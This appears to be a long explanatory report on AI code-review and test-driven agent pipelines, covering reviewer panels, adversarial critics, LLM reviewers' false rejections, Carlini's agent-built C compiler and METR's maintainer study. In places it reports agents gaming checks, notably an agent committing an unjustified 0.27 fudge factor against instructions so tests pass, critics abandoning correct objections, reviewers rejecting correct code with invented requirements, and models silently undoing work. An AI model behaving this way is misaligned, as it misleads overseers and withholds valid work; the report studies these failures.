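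Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of defects and the misses are independent. At least two reviewers then report 89.6% of the defects, exactly one reports 9.6%, and all three miss 0.8%. Ignoring solo findings would therefore raise the share of missed defects from 0.8% to 10.4%. But most false alarms are also solo findings. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of raising a particular mistaken objection, there is a 24.3% chance that exactly one will raise it and only a 2.8% chance that two or more will. Whoever checks the solo findings has to pick a few real defects out of many false alarms, and the designers of a pipeline meant to run unattended will be tempted to skip that check. Models also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

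Roy's own results favour fixed rules over panels of models where a rule is possible. To test the checks on the signal product, the pipeline planted bad signals, some of which were true but out of date. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of these outdated signals. Adding a panel of three models didn't help much, as it caught between none and two per round and never improved. Fixed rules, including a list of stale market stories, then caught all the outdated signals for more than 40 rounds. The rules were written with these failures in mind, so they may do worse on new kinds of bad signals.

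### What zero regressions means

Over about seven weeks and at least 285 rounds, the Kitchen Loop merged 1,094 pull requests, 728 for the trading product and 366 for the signal product. Roy reports zero regressions, meaning that the pipeline's own regression tests detected no merged change that broke something that used to work. Roy acknowledges that there may be regressions the tests missed.

For the trading product, these tests run a set of sample strategies on a copy of a blockchain and check that the right amounts of money move. The full set runs once a week, and a shorter version runs in every round. From round 53 to round 74, the sample strategies tested blindly because an access key was missing from their environment. Roy cites this as an example of the pipeline repairing itself, since it eventually detected and fixed the problem. But a regression during those rounds could easily have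 gone undetected, and the regression total for the period is still zero.

During the same weeks, agents trying out the product found no new bugs for 16 rounds in a row (55 to 70), which Roy presents as a sign of maturity. Those trials are separate from the regression tests, so the missing key may not explain the result. But more serious bugs turned up soon afterwards. In round 83, for example, agents found that a token was missing from the product's list for one blockchain, which broke every strategy that used it.

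People did see regressions. Roy says people most often stepped in to fix a badly resolved merge conflict, where two changes touch the same lines and a model has to combine them. The models sometimes silently undid earlier work, and a person had to notice and restore it. Roy calls these cases regressions too but doesn't say how many there were. The count omits them because it covers only what the automatic tests detected.

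A count of zero also depends on how sensitive the tests are. If ten of the 1,094 changes had broken something and the tests had a 10% chance of detecting each one, there would still be a 35% chance that they missed all ten. Planting regressions in the trading product, as the pipeline planted bad signals in the other product, would show whether the actual detection rate is closer to 10% or 90%.

Roy also reports no production outages or lost data. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and had no direct access to live systems or customers' money, which explains most of that record.

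## A reviewer, a critic and the problem of false agreement

The models in the Kitchen Loop's panels work separately, but two agents can also argue about a review until they agree. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a protocol in which a critic challenges the reviewer's findings before the coding agent acts on them. The protocol did well on programming problems, but its first version scored lower than a single reviewer when reviewing other people's pull requests, because the two agents tended to agree whether or not they had good grounds.

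### Two loops around a frozen draft

The coding agent first produces a plan or a piece of code. The protocol then has four steps:

1. A reviewer reads the work and writes a review, which ends with either an approval or a request for changes.
2. A critic, which starts fresh with the same material, asks whether each finding is a real fault and whether the reviewer missed any.
3. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers and may change the review. They continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
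4. The coding agent edits the work to address the agreed findings, and a new discussion starts on the new version.

The first three steps form an inner loop, during which the work is frozen and the agents exchange only text. Without the freeze, the coding agent might start rewriting code because of a finding the critic was about to refute. The fourth step completes the outer loop.

The work passes only if the reviewer finds no flaws on first reading a version and the critic agrees immediately. Any disagreement leads to another round, even if the disagreement ends in approval. This can waste effort on good work. Suppose the reviewer approves sound code 60% of the time and the critic accepts 80% of those approvals. Only 48% of sound versions would pass each round, so sound code would need about two rounds on average, and each failed round may prompt an unnecessary edit.

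On larger tasks, the plan and the code go through the protocol separately. The plan names the cause of the problem, the proposed fix, the alternatives, the risks and the files to change. The coding agent may not write code until the others have accepted the plan. But in the test on real repositories, the instructions allowed at most two outer rounds for each pass, so work could proceed with objections unresolved.

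### 105 programming problems

Qiu and Gill first tested the protocol on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks with hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from 2025, played every role.

| Method | Agents | Solved, of all 105 | Solved, of 57 hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
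| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

MARS is an earlier design in which three reviewers work separately and a fifth agent combines their reviews. The paper gives MARS's score as 85% in the text but 82% in the table. The 82% is consistent with another statement in the text, that MARS scored five points below Adversarial Review.

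Self-review and independent reviewers made almost no difference, as expected if copies of the same model miss the same faults. Adversarial Review solved about 91 problems, compared with 81 without review. If the two sets of results came from unrelated problems, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −1 to 20 percentage points.

Both methods worked on the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive than comparing totals. Its result depends on how many problems were gained (failures that became successes) and how many were lost (successes that became failures). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 500 trials if 10 problems were gained and none lost, but about once in 19 if 16 were gained and 6 lost. Qiu and Gill report only the totals, not these counts. The lead over MARS is about five problems, which is too few to rule out chance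 even if Adversarial Review lost none.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the coding agent edited its work only once after an ordinary review, whereas Adversarial Review could send it back repeatedly. A comparison with a single reviewer that repeated its review until it found no more problems would show how much the critic adds, but Qiu and Gill didn't run one.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted gains and losses separately, using newer models on 116 LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer read a draft without running it and wrote the final program.

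| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before | Solved after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

A reviewing model from another company helped in one direction and did harm in the other, so the reviewer needs to be good at the task, not just from a different provider. Reviewing its own work helped GPT-5.5, though it had not helped Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5 had spent less than half as long on its drafts as Opus, so the review may mainly have given it more time to think.

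For anyone who can use both models, the best choice was to have Opus write without a reviewer. Opus alone solved 106 problems at 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Opus as its reviewer solved 104 at 44 cents each.

In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read, harmful reviews often replaced a working solution with a new one that failed. The prompt encouraged this by requiring every reviewer to submit a complete program. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer and critic can only write findings, which should make needless rewrites less likely.

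### The critic gives in

Finding faults in someone else's code is a different task from solving a problem, so Qiu and Gill also ran the inner loop alone on 100 real pull requests. These came from *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark that compares a model's comments with those human reviewers made before the change was merged. A judge model, GPT-5.2, identifies which comments describe the same issue.

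The score is called F1. Precision P is the share of the model's comments that match a human one, and recall R is the share of human comments that the model matched. Then

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

If a model makes five comments and two of them match two of the four human comments, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. A model that flags everything gains recall but loses precision, and one that reports only the finding it is most confident in does the opposite.

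| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, first version | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 0.533 |

Qiu and Gill read individual cases to find out why the first version came last. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three vague concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative bug. The judge classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

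In another case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the bug was left out of the review. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, reported the bug.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The protocol rewarded agreement, which an agent can reach by giving up a correct objection. An agent working alone can also give up a correct objection, as Anthropic's browser-testing evaluator did when it found real faults and then talked itself into approving the work.

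The revised prompts replaced the critic's two verdicts, agree and disagree, with three:

- Agree. The reviewer keeps every finding as it stands.
- Disagree with evidence. The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer corrects or drops it.
- Disagree without evidence. The critic doubts a finding but can't cite code against it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it.

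Suppose the reviewer of the swimming pool's code reports the double refund and the critic questions it. To drop the finding, the reviewer now has to cite the line that locks the booking, rather than assume that the database handles this. The code has no such line, so the reviewer can't drop the finding.

Under the new prompts, the reviewer must include any missed bug that the critic adds, but the critic doesn't have to cite code for it. Speculative additions like the one in the first case could therefore still get through.

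The gain from 0.457 to 0.533 is also less certain than it looks, because Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after reading cases from the benchmark and then scored the new version on the same 100 pull requests. Testing on new pull requests would have shown whether the change helps in general. Qiu and Gill also give no margins of error. If we guess that the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pull requests, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.03. The rise of 0.076 would then be hard to explain by chance, but the revised version's lead of 0.03 over two independent reviewers could be due to chance.

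The reference answers are also imperfect because human reviewers miss things, so a correct comment that no person made can count against a model. To check the judge, Kumar relabelled 30 of its decisions without seeing its answers, and 25 matched. None of the eight models Kumar tested found more than 31% of the issues that people had raised. Even with perfect precision, a recall of 31% gives an F1 of 0.47, so Qiu and Gill probably counted matches more generously. Their scores are useful for comparing their methods, but they don't show how much a reviewer would catch in practice.

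### 500 real issues

The third test used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 issues from Python projects that SWE-Proof also used. Claude Code followed the protocol from written instructions, with one pass for the plan and another for the code. It solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% with no review. These runs used the original prompts, so they don't test the remedy for false agreement.

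The protocol solved 18 more issues than the agent did without review, using about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). The difference would be statistically significant if the protocol failed on no more than about 28 of the issues that the agent solved without review, but Qiu and Gill don't report that number. They also didn't try a simpler method with the same token budget, such as making several separate attempts and using a test to choose among them.

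Two cases show how the argument between reviewer and critic can help or hurt. In the first, clearing a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib also erased settings that hid some of its labels. The two methods compared with Adversarial Review tried to restore the settings afterwards, and their patches failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it. The final patch stopped the settings from being erased and was the only one to pass.

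The other case was an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, that asked for one new option when writing tables. During plan review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The coding agent added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. The unreviewed agent had solved the issue with a smaller change.

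### Reviewers that reject correct code

The stopping rule works only if the agents recognise correct work. Zhou's reviewer often didn't, rejecting 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, a study from March 2026, found the same tendency on much simpler code. It gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the written requirement. The models couldn't run any code.

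The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third added a request to fix any program the model rejected. The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
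|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked for a verdict alone. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, with Gemini and Mistral rejecting slightly fewer correct programs. On MBPP, the largest collection, GPT-4o rejected 87.9% of correct programs and Claude rejected 62.3% when given the longest prompt. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that the program has a bug.

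These models are old and the programs are short, so the rates don't apply to current reviewers. The models' reasons are more useful. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that wasn't in the task.

The proposed remedy is to test the model's fix. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a filter runs both versions on the task's reference tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix either behaves the same or fails, the filter overturns the rejection. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model tries again, at most twice.

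Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. The starting rates don't always match the earlier results for the same prompt. Claude's starting rate on HumanEval was 46% here and 36% before, which suggests that the rates vary a good deal between runs.

The filter benefits from the benchmark's reliable reference tests, which most pipelines lack. Because the correct programs pass these tests, a simpler rule that ignored the reviewer whenever the tests passed would have removed every false rejection. In a real pipeline, the coding agent often writes the tests, and people want a reviewer partly because those tests may be wrong.

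A pipeline without trusted tests can still require reviewers to provide evidence it can execute. The study suggests making a reviewer quote the requirement and give an input for which the code violates it. If a reviewer claims that the pool's refund is wrong when the clocks change, it should give a booking time, a cancellation time and the refund the specification requires, so that the pipeline can run that case.

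### Auditing a long list of findings

A second check is most useful when the first produces many false findings, as it does in *VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks processor designs. VSpector takes rules from the official documents for RISC-V, an open processor standard, and has a model look for places where a design breaks them. It checked 5,685 rules across two designs and found 1,083 possible violations.

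Two audits then examined these candidates. The first searched the full set of documents for an exception or a more permissive reading. The second searched the design's code to see whether the supposed violation could occur and have a visible effect. Both could read the original argument, but neither had to reach agreement with the model that wrote it. Neither could add findings, so they couldn't add more speculation.

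In one candidate finding, a processor failed to send a signal after a critical error. The first audit rejected the finding because another official document allowed a different response when a certain setting was on. In another candidate, the code appeared to raise a forbidden error, but the second audit traced the code further and found that a later step always cancelled the error.

The audits left 217 candidates. People inspected all of them and confirmed 148, a precision of 68.2%. Many of these shared a cause, so they represented 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them new. Developers have fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11.

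Jia and colleagues report a precision of 13.7% (148 of 1,083) before the audits. This is a minimum, because nobody inspected the 866 rejected candidates. If 5% of those were real, the audits discarded 43 true violations, and the original precision was 17.6%. The improvement in precision would still be large, but the system would have lost more than a fifth of its true findings.

The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the original search and both audits, yet the audits rejected quite different candidates. The first alone would have rejected 699 and the second 583. If their decisions were unrelated, about 376 candidates would have been on both lists, and the actual number was 416. Giving each audit its own question and documents probably helped, but in the 69 false findings that survived, both audits had misread the documents or the code in the same way as the original search.

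The audits accounted for $39 of the $909 the whole system spent on checking. Assuming a person would need half an hour to inspect each candidate, the audits saved 433 hours.

The benefit of an audit depends on how many findings are false. Suppose an audit removes 93% of false findings, as VSpector's did if all its rejections were right, and also loses 10% of true ones. If 13.7% of 1,000 findings are true, the audit removes about 800 false ones and loses about 14 true ones. If 90% are true, it removes 93 false ones and loses 90 true ones, which would rarely be worth it.

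### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used a longer series of checks to look for faults in widely used software. In the first two stages, some agents argue that a candidate fault is real and others try to refute it. Some of the refuters see only the claim, so that the argument for it can't sway them. Candidates that survive get a practical test where one is possible, then go to a critic from a different model family.

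Over 31 days, the process discarded about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. This share doesn't measure accuracy, because a process that discarded candidates at random could reach it too. Maintainers and standards bodies accepted many of the surviving findings, which is better evidence of accuracy. Agarwal worked alone, developed the method during the project and assigned many of the discards to stages afterwards. The settled version of the method discarded 83% of 30 candidates.

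An early failure led Agarwal to make the practical test compulsory. More than 80 agents had worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the ten of them assigned to review one supposed security flaw all confirmed it. Another agent, which had not seen the discussion, then compiled the library and ran three cases. The flaw would have made the library respond differently to two kinds of bad input, but the responses were identical. The reviewers had all relied on the same assumption, which held for ordinary messages but not for the altered ones an attacker would send.

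If ten reviewers each had a 20% chance of endorsing a false finding, and their errors were independent, all ten would endorse it about once in 10 million cases. But if 2% of false findings rest on an assumption that every copy of the model shares, all the copies will endorse at least 2% of false findings, however many copies review them. A reviewer from another model family can help. In one project, a critic from a different family found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that agents from a single family had approved.

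Reviewers can also unanimously reject a true finding. In another project, they agreed to drop a real fault because triggering it seemed to require an impractically large file. Agarwal asked a new agent to look for a smaller file that would work, and it found one. The process has no automatic way to recover such findings, and Agarwal didn't measure how many true findings it lost.

Practical tests can also mislead. One test program appeared to confirm a leak in an encryption library, but it had detected a value that it had calculated itself. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the behaviour of the software being examined.

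## A C compiler built against test suites

In Agarwal's OpenSSL case, a short program settled a question that ten reviewers had got wrong. A C compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, is well suited to development that relies almost entirely on tests. C has a written standard, large test suites already exist, and GCC, a trusted older compiler, can translate the same programs for comparison. In February 2026, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a new compiler under these conditions.

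The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

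The model also had detailed knowledge of compilers. Lattner (2026), the engineer who built the Clang compiler, judges in the review *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler system, into Rust.

### Tests written for agents

Each agent worked in a loop. It picked a task, changed the code, merged the result and started again in a new session with no memory of the last one. No agent coordinated the others, so each had to work out what to do next from the tests. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader who objected that the project still needed a human engineer, who kept redesigning tests and rescuing stuck agents.

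Long test output fills an agent's context window, so the test harness printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log file. Agents also have no sense of time and will spend hours running tests, so the harness had a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

Each agent ran the same sample of tests every time, but the sample differed between agents. If an agent's sample had changed between runs, it couldn't have told whether a new failure came from its latest edit or from a test it hadn't run before. Sixteen independent 10% samples cover only about 81% of the tests, and an agent whose change breaks a single test has only a 10% chance of catching it in its own sample. Quick sampled runs are useful for guiding work, but the full suite needs to run before a merge.

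Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added continuous integration, which tests every change automatically, and enforced it strictly so that new commits couldn't break existing code. Carlini doesn't report how many changes this gate blocked. When Carlini tried to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses, the agents' changes often broke something else. A gate can reject such changes, but an agent still has to find one that works.

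### Finding the file that breaks the kernel

With hundreds of separate tests, 16 agents can work on 16 different failures. But compiling the Linux kernel is more like one enormous test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A compiler translates the kernel's source files one at a time, and a linker joins the results, so one kernel can contain files compiled by two compilers. The new harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it broke, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

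Suppose a kernel has eight files, A to H, and the new compiler mistranslates only F.

| Build | Files for the new compiler | Files for GCC | Kernel | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D | Breaks | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | E, F | A, B, C, D, G, H | Breaks | E, F |
| 3 | E | A, B, C, D, F, G, H | Works | F |

Each build halves the number of suspect files, so the search stays short even for a real kernel. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) counted 2,844 C files in one kernel build, and halving finds a single bad file among them in at most 12 builds.

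The random selection also lets the agents work in parallel. If the new compiler mistranslates 20 kernel files and each agent uses it to compile a random 5% of the kernel, each agent has a 64% chance of getting at least one of the 20, and different agents will usually get different ones.

Some files failed only in pairs. For example, C and F might each use too much of the memory that function calls share, so that the kernel crashes only when the new compiler compiles both. Build 1 would then work, as would a build that gave the new compiler A to D, but a build that gave it all eight files would fail. For these cases, Carlini used delta debugging, which starts with the full failing set and removes files in small groups. If GCC takes over A and B and the kernel still breaks, they stay with GCC. If GCC then takes over C and D and the kernel works, at least one of them matters, so both go back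 to the new compiler. The search continues with smaller groups until only C and F remain.

A working kernel rules out compilation errors only in the parts of a file that the test run uses. If the new compiler mistranslated the driver for a device that the test machine doesn't have, the kernel would still boot.

### What the tests left out

Carlini lists several parts that the compiler lacks. Booting Linux on x86 requires some 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, because the agents' own were still buggy. This may explain why a test on harshanu.space, with a different setup, compiled all 2,844 files without an error but then produced about 40,784 linker errors.

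The compiled programs are slow. Carlini assigned one agent to make the output efficient but describes no gate that would have blocked slow code, and the output was less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the two compilers on eight standard benchmark programs. Performance was more than 70% lower on average with Claude's compiler, and some programs executed over ten times as many instructions. harshanu.space got identical files with and without the compiler's optimization option.

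In harshanu.space's test, the database SQLite took 2 hours and 6 minutes to finish a job that took 10.3 seconds when GCC had compiled it without optimization, 737 times as long. But one query accounted for 98% of that time. The rest took about two minutes, roughly 12 times as long as with GCC.

harshanu.space blames the slow query on about a billion steps that each take several times longer. That can't explain a query that ran 158,000 times slower, because repeating a step doesn't change the ratio. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps, so it must have found the answer in a quicker way. Perhaps the new compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that chooses a method. The answers were still correct, so a test that compared only answers would have passed.

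Lattner calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" but suspects that the agents worked toward passing tests instead of building general solutions. For instance, the optimizer rereads the finished assembly text when it should work on the compiler's internal representation of the program. Lattner also thinks the compiler hard-codes what its tests need instead of reading the system's header files, which declare standard functions. Carlini rates the code as reasonable but far below an expert's.

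The tests also gave the agents little reason to make the compiler reject invalid programs. According to *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's documentation, each test consists of a program and its expected output. A compiler can pass such tests even if it accepts invalid programs. shbhmrzd (2026), in *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, gave both compilers six broken programs. GCC flagged all six, two of them only with a warning. The new compiler flagged two and silently compiled the other four, including one that called a two-argument function with three arguments.

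The C standard covers this in 80 clauses of constraints, whose violations a compiler must report. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) points to a free collection of tests for these constraints. The project could have used such tests as a gate, but nobody had set one up.

### Two hundred thousand random programs

Randomly generated programs are a good check on whether agents have fitted a compiler to its tests, because the agents can't have seen them. Regehr (2026) used two generators from his research group. YARPGen generates each program along with its expected output. Csmith doesn't provide expected output, so the tester compiles each program with two compilers and compares the results.

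An earlier report on the project's website found that the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use it to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 more YARPGen programs produced no mistranslations. About 200,000 programs from Csmith, which had not been used to find the 11 bugs, also produced none. With no failures in 200,000 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 67,000 for programs of that kind.

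Most of the bugs were basic mistakes about numbers. One failing program divided 3,357,492,005 by 3. C can store that number in 32 bits, but the same bits mean −937,475,291 if the compiler treats them as a signed number, and several of the bugs came from confusing the two. Regehr says such bugs would not turn up in a serious compiler, and that this compiler isn't even a useful prototype by professional standards.

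Lattner had predicted that the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite. The first round of random tests supports that, but 11 fixes were enough, which suggests that the underlying design was sound. But the generators cover only part of C, and they don't test error messages or speed.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports a similar result for Axon, a compiler that an agent had developed against one small set of benchmarks. Most random inputs exposed a defect or made Axon's built-in checker discard an optimization. After a coding agent made a small number of repairs, new inputs caused no such problems. In both projects, the agents seem to have left isolated bugs, with little sign that they had tailored the whole compiler to its tests.

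### Solving the wrong problem

Carlini warns that the program that checks an agent's work must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." An agent working unattended keeps changing the code until the check passes, even if the check is faulty.

This happened once during Regehr's repairs. One of the shortened programs contained undefined behavior, so the C standard doesn't say what the program should do. Two correct compilers can give different results for such a program, so the difference from GCC wasn't evidence of a compiler bug. Codex tried to fix the compiler anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and discarded the work, but an unattended pipeline might have merged it.

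In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) adapted Carlini's method to a program that predicts how galaxies cluster, using an established program as the oracle. The agent fixed 10 of 15 recorded problems on its own, but it spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. The oracle revealed errors in the numbers but not the flaw in the design.

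Later, two of the nine outputs were still off by 1% to 2%. The agent tried correction factors between 0 and 1, found that 0.27 brought every output within 1% of the reference, and committed it. All the tests passed. But 0.27 appeared in neither the theory nor the reference program, and it would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. Nguyen's instructions had banned fudge factors, but the agent treated this one as an ordinary parameter. Nguyen asked where the number came from and within the hour had it replaced with the correct repair, which took three lines and needed no tuned number.

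Nguyen considers a compiler "precisely the case" where comparison with an oracle is enough. It is largely enough for checking what compiled programs compute, but in Carlini's project, too, it did not detect the slow code or the missing error messages.

### Software without a GCC

Few projects have an oracle this good. The swimming pool's tests are based only on the specification, so they repeat any mistakes in it. The tests in an ordinary repository are also usually much weaker than a compiler's. If the pool were replacing an old booking system, the old system's output could be used to check the features it already had, though the new system would inherit its errors. That output couldn't be used to check a cancellation feature that the old system never had.

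Rewriting existing software is therefore the closest match to Carlini's project. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had parallel agents translate CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from one proof language to another. One expert directed the agents, and the work took about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later.

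All of this passed the builds, but other agents compared the translation with the original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". A proof checker would accept a proof of "True" at once, just as a verifier accepts a sorting program that returns an empty list. The reviewing agents could catch the fault because they had the original statements, and the team repaired the translated ones before anyone built proofs on them.

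## Patches that pass their tests and fail closer inspection

Most projects have no trusted older program to compare new code against, so they rely on tests that people wrote for particular bugs. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues that SWE-Proof also used, counts a patch as successful if it passes the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers of some of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written patches. They would have rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the tests.

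### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

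For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. The researchers didn't tell maintainers whether a person or a model had written the patch. Maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but this didn't make them harsher or more lenient as they went on.

The study counts every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. False rejections therefore seem rare in this benchmark, and the problem is that the tests pass patches that maintainers would reject.

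### What the human baseline changes

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR included 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68%. Few of the rejected patches can have been bad, since the maintainers rated the 47 as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. Some of the disagreement is over final details that only some maintainers insist on.

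To allow for this, the study divides each model's merge rate by the human one:

normalised merge rate = share of patches merged ÷ 0.68.

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge 34%. The normalised merge rate is 50%. Normalising doesn't change the test score, because all the human patches pass the tests, so the gap between tests and maintainers is 10 points instead of 26.

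Across the five models, the gap averaged 24.2 points with this adjustment and 34.9 without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of them. That is roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for that small sample. The baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between 15 and 29 points. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that overly strict reviewers reject sound AI patches as often as sound human ones.

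The gap persisted under a more lenient criterion, so the maintainers' fussiness doesn't explain it. When the researchers counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, about 85% of the human patches succeeded, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The gap looks larger when measured by task length. When success means passing the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That figure falls to about 8 minutes when maintainers judge the patches. The benchmark's tasks vary too little in length for either number to be precise.

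### Style or broken function

Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code or for failing to fix the issue. Better tests could have caught only the last two problems. Tests don't check style, so a patch that works but ignores the project's conventions is not a false acceptance. A linter or clearer instructions could prevent many rejections of such patches.

METR charts the split but does not give the shares as numbers. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors.

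The mix of failures also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that hadn't fixed the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many failures were now for code quality alone rather than for failing tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than the Anthropic models'.

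### How far the result carries

Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers had no linter or test results, because those tools couldn't run on the old versions of the projects. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch already in the project. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

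The evidence about progress over time is weaker. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When only models that led the field at release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone it reverses. The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line predicted the later merge rates better than a rising one, but five models are too few to tell slow progress from none.

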